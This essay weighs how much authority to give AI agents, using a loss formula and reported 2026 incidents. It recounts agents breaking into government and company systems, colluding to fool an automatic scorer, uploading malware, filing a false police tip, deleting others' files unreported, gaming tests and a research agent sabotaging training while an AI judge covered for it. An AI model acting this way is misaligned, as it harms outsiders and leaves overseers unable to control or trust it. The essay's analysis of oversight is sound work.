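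Doctronic tried to limit patients' claims in its terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company whose liability is capped that low has little financial reason to prevent a fatal bleed. In its memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans such terms for Nolla from the start. Neither change settles what a patient would have to prove. A court could ask whether a careful doctor would have issued the prescription, or treat the program as a defective product.

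The state can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, and says it can also modify the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. But the agreement names no event that would automatically require doctors to approve every renewal again. Setting such triggers in advance would make it harder to explain away a bad result once thousands of people depend on the service. Two obvious triggers would be a serious injury that the AI probably caused and a drop below a fixed level in how often doctors agree with the AI. A major software update, a new drug or a new age group should also bring back full review, at least for the cases it affects.

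Triggers work only if someone notices the problem. Suppose a program issues 1,000 renewals a month and five contain a serious error. A random sample of 100 has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Those 100 reviews would do more good if doctors chose them by how much harm an error could cause. If 50 of the renewals were for blood thinners, doctors could check all 50 and use the other 50 reviews for a random sample of the rest.

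## AI agents and how much authority to give them

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's files. Nobody can list its permitted choices the way Utah could list the drugs each prescribing program was allowed to choose from, because the same agent might plan a trip and reorganise a database on the same day. Its user has to decide which jobs it may do alone, which need approval and which it should not be able to do at all.

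The risk from AI agents is hard to measure. Waymo can count crashes per mile, but agents have no common unit, because one task may be to summarise a memo and the next to move money. They also lack fixed operating conditions, since an agent with internet access can reach systems that its developers never considered. New versions also arrive quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of test runs and Neon in 8.0%, so experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

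Self-driving cars and prescribing programs mostly do harm by making mistakes. An agent can also do harm by completing its task in a way nobody authorised. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a check, but this might hide the problem the scientists needed to see.

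### Four incidents in 2026

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

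The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, apparently because OpenAI had assumed that a research task carried little risk. The task itself was low-risk, but the agent's access to the internet was not. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Something an agent does once in 100 million runs will happen about ten times in every billion.

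OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it told them to pursue advanced techniques and made them less likely to refuse. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them, much as Boeing relied on pilots to contain MCAS. The containment failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben.

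The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found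 no attempt at concealment. The testers had wrongly assumed that the simulation was sealed, and they could not count on a model to stop when it found signs that a system was real.

In the fourth incident, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. The harm an agent can do by filling in web forms depends on who reads them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes this kind of behaviour. In most of the cases Anthropic found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but the police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable".

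Official responses focused as much on the delays as on the damage. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network but called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

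Other countries may hear about such incidents only if a company chooses to report them. In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) found that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the case, although the EU AI Act might. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before it became public. If a company decides which cases to publish, nobody outside it can judge how often its agents misbehave.

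### Scaling permission to risk

DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty after assessing and bounding the risk. The limits on an agent's tools and the requirements for approval should depend on how much harm an action could do, how uncertain it is, how easily someone could undo it, and how likely anyone is to notice a failure. The assessment has to come first, because controls designed for a small risk will not contain a large one. OpenAI's controls on the Medicare agent suited a research task but were far too weak to contain a break-in.

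Severity, reversibility and the chance of detection can go into one sum. Let $H$ be the harm from a mistake that nobody reverses, $F$ the cost of putting it right, and $s$ the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time. The average loss from a mistake is then

$$L = sF + (1-s)H$$

Suppose an office agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, whatever the action. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Harm if not reversed | Chance of reversing in time | Cost of reversing | Average loss per mistake | Average loss per action |
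|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email for its user to send | £100 | 95% | £1 | £6 | 6p |
| Book a refundable hotel room | £200 | 90% | £5 | £25 | 25p |
| Delete old customer files that have a backup | £20,000 | 98% | £100 | £498 | £5 |
| Pay a £200,000 invoice | £200,000 | 50% | £500 | £100,250 | £1,003 |

A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents. When an agent drafts an email for a user, she will read it anyway, so it needs no further check. Asking her to approve a hotel booking might cost £1 of her time and catch 90% of mistakes, but this would save only about 22p per booking on average, so the agent should make the booking and tell her afterwards.

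Someone could check the files before the agent deletes them. If the check cost £10 and caught 80% of mistakes, it would prevent an average loss of only £4 per deletion when the files are backed up, so the agent should go ahead without it. Without a backup, the average loss per deletion would rise to £200, and the same check would prevent £160 of that. Making an action reversible can therefore remove the need for approval, and keeping a backup is often cheaper than paying someone to check.

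For the large payment, a £30 phone call to the supplier that catches 90% of mistakes prevents about £900 of loss on average, so the agent should never pay without one. Even with the call, one payment in 1,000 will go wrong. Suppose a clerk makes mistakes at that same rate without the call. If using the agent saves £20 of her time but requires the £30 call, the firm is £10 worse off. In that case, the firm should let the agent prepare the payment and have the clerk send it.

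Uncertainty about the failure rate changes whether some actions are worth checking. If the firm's only evidence is 100 actions without a mistake, the rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three. At that rate, checking deletions saves £12 and becomes worthwhile even with a backup. Approving hotel bookings saves only 66p, so it still isn't worthwhile.

The table also applies only if the agent does no more than its user asked. The Medicare agent's assignment was more like drafting an email than paying an invoice, yet it ended in a break-in. Permissions should therefore depend on the worst an agent could do with its access, as well as on its current task. An agent that drafts emails does not need the company's bank password. DeBardeleben argues that a modest model that can only queue proposed changes may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs.

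Limits on single actions can also miss a series of actions that is harmful as a whole. An agent that may pay up to £10,000 without approval could make 20 payments of £9,000, so its daily total needs a limit too. DeBardeleben recommends auditing long sequences of actions for signs that an agent's reach is growing or its records are getting worse. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, wants every autonomous act to be authorised, audited and reversible. His model sets thresholds for calling in a human based on the level of risk and the amount at stake. He leaves their calibration to future work, but this is the hard part, because a threshold of £500 would produce a very different workplace from one of £50,000.

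### Who approves the approval?

Approval helps only if the approver can notice what the agent missed. Using another AI model as the approver costs little, but it may share a weakness with the agent. In simulated experiments by Anthropic that DeBardeleben describes, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection declined to report the sabotage. DeBardeleben wants the reviewer to have a different task, independent information or, ideally, a separate design. Even then, models trained on similar data will share some blind spots.

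Human approval can fail to provide meaningful oversight. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several coding agents ask users to approve commands whose consequences the users cannot realistically assess in the time available. Explanations do not necessarily help. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that Lumbroso cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

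Lumbroso would require an agent to state, for every consequential choice, what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. The payment agent might record that it paid because the bank details matched those on the supplier's last invoice, and that it would otherwise have stopped. An auditor could then give it a copy of the invoice with different bank details and see whether it stops. The agent can still state a false condition, but a test like this can expose it, whereas an auditor cannot test an explanation such as "the invoice looked correct".

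### What a cheating rate implies

Gray Swan published its first cheating rates in December 2026. According to Faisal, each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

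The last two columns of the table show what the rates would mean if they applied to ordinary work and each task were independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | Expected cheats in 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least one in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 55% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 98% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | Over 99% |

The differences matter when choosing a model, because a firm that checks every suspicious result would have ten times as many to check from Gemini 4 Neon as from GPT-6.2 Astra. But the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated on 4.1% of tasks, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

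As with the filing program, an average may not show where the failures happen. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A firm whose work resembles that scenario should avoid the model, while most other firms could use it without trouble. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful to a buyer than the overall rank.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how severe the cheating is. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 of users' public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 41% of them negligible, 38% minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If 3.4% of the cheating in Gray Swan's results were also severe, 1,000 tasks would produce about 0.3 severe cases with GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4 with Claude Fable 5.2 and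 2.7 with Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures are very rough. Nobody has verified the reports, which cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides cheating, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than a skipped test. The reports also don't show how many tasks went well. Still, a company running 1,000 tasks a day could not ignore even 0.3 severe cases per 1,000, or about two a week.

A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test, although they did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Resistance to hijacking may matter more than a low cheating rate for an agent that reads email from strangers.

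### Why ordinary work may differ from the test

Test scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that many ordinary tasks, such as summarising a memo, do not. The true rate could therefore be well below Gray Swan's figure for most office work, but far higher for work with difficult goals and automatic scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

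Models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Suppose an agent recognises 60% of test scenarios and never cheats in those, but cheats in 2% of the rest. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but in real work it would cheat in 20 of every 1,000 tasks rather than eight.

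But recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's models attacked real systems after their testers had told them that everything was simulated. MIRI also describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online. Agents like these might cheat less in work they believed was real. A firm that knows only that a model recognises tests therefore cannot tell whether the model's score is too low or too high. To find out, testers would have to compare the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal a test.

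Agents also increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

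Cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. In one experiment, 34% of agents went on to cheat after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents also carried the habit over to a new problem. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A firm that runs agents in teams should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record, not just mark it rejected. It should also test the team as a whole, because testing agents separately may greatly understate how often they cheat together.

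The measured rates may also understate how often agents cheat, and the missed cases tend to be the ones that would also fool a user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an AI monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. NIST likewise warns that the figures from its own review of agent tests reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

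### From small tasks to large ones

Many people would give an agent small jobs first and increase its authority if it did well. This approach reveals faults that occur regardless of the stakes. For example, an agent that misreads dates will book the wrong hotel night long before it pays an invoice late. The approach works poorly for faults that appear only when more is at stake.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 70% chance that an agent is sound in tasks of every size, a 20% chance that it cheats in 1% of all tasks, and a 10% chance that it behaves well in small tasks but badly in large ones. After 500 small tasks without a problem, the firm can almost rule out the second possibility, and its confidence that the agent is sound rises from 70% to 87%. No number of further clean small tasks would raise that confidence above 87.5%, because an agent that behaves badly only in large tasks would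 have the same perfect record.

An agent can be less reliable on important tasks than on routine ones without plotting anything. Large payments attract more determined fraudsters than hotel bookings do. Important jobs are often more complicated and have more obstacles, and the 2026 incidents involved agents that kept going when something blocked them. A company might also train an agent mainly on routine tasks because there are more of them.

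*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that bad behaviour at low stakes is a warning about higher-stakes settings. For example, an agent that deletes another team's file to free up space may delete a customer database for the same reason. There is some experimental support for this view. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

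Still, some cheating may be specific to tests. An agent that tampers with an automatic scorer has no scorer to tamper with when it books a hotel. This is only partly reassuring, because the importance of a goal does not limit the harm an agent can do in pursuing it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a real company to improve their score on a test, even though nothing of value depended on that score.

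According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that cheating could have worse consequences even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. If GPT-6.2 Astra's successor also cheated in 0.8% of tasks but each cheat did ten times as much harm, users would need to restrict its permissions more tightly than Astra's.

Direct evidence of how an agent handles large tasks is better than evidence from small ones, and a firm can collect some of it safely. It could have the agent propose large payments while a clerk decides on each one without seeing the proposal. If 3,000 proposals contained no serious mistake, the firm could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below one in 1,000. But a firm that makes 20 such payments a month would need more than 12 years to collect that many proposals, and it would have replaced the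 agent many times by then. Firms could pool their records, much as aviation regulators count failures across a whole fleet. Otherwise, it is sensible to limit the loss that a single mistake can cause.

### The case for wider delegation

Tight control also has disadvantages. Even in its response to the Hugging Face attack, Australia's cyber intelligence agency stressed the "significant opportunities" of increasingly capable agents alongside their risks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Goujon argues that large organisations' computer systems now have so many interacting parts that human teams cannot respond to faults quickly enough. He aims for agents to fix faults in under a minute but has not tested whether they can.

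Suppose an outage costs a company £1,000 a minute and getting a restart approved takes 15 minutes. Waiting for approval then costs £15,000. If an agent chooses the wrong restart 1% of the time and each mistake costs £50,000, letting it act alone costs £500 on average. A company that required approval for every important action would lose a lot of money here for very little extra safety.

Frequent requests for approval can also make approval a weaker safeguard. If an agent asks 200 times a day, its user will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, and may miss the one request that mattered. Removing 190 trivial requests would give the user time to read the other ten.

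Employees also break rules, but Gray Swan compares models only with one another. If employees broke the rules in 2% of similar tasks, replacing them with an agent that did so in 0.8% would be an improvement, as long as the agent's violations were no more serious. Cheating rates also seem to be falling quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%.

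Finally, the incidents of 2026 did little direct damage given how many there were, and some are a poor guide to how ordinary office agents behave. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of its public models.

### The case for restraint

Small losses so far are weak evidence that future losses will be small. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach weeks after it happened, so it could not have stepped in if the agent had gone on to do something worse. In the loss formula, the chance $s$ of reversing the harm in time was close to zero. By contrast, people can see within minutes that a restart has gone wrong, which is a large part of why it makes sense to delegate restarts to an agent.

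The risk also often fell on outsiders. Services Australia, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in the tests and gained nothing from them. A company that weighs only its own savings against its own losses will give its agents too much authority, for the same reason that a firm liable for only part of the damage will accept too high a failure rate.

DeBardeleben adds that people who misuse authority know they may lose their jobs or reputations, while an agent has no career to protect. He calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*. He partly accepts the objection that an agent, like an autopilot, doesn't need to fear dismissal because its maker and operator are responsible for it. But he replies that liability applies only after harm has occurred, so it protects people only if it leads companies to install controls beforehand, such as narrow permissions,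 complete logs and a way to stop the agent from outside.

His argument is strongest for shortcuts that are hard to see. A dishonest clerk who hides a problem has to worry that someone will find it next year. With an agent, the company has to create that pressure by searching for hidden problems and, whenever it finds one, restricting what the agent can do. The argument gives no reason to withhold tasks such as booking refundable hotel rooms, where the user will soon see any mistake and can correct it cheaply.

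Agents need such limits even when they behave well in tests. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour when it launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it still restricted the model to approved users because of the damage its hacking ability could do. An office can apply the same reasoning by letting an agent act alone where mistakes are visible and easy to undo. It can extend this to more tasks by adding backups, delays and better logs. Actions that are irreversible, hard to detect or harmful to outsiders should need independent approval, however good the agent's record on small tasks. Each new version should start with narrower permissions until it has repeated the old version's tests.
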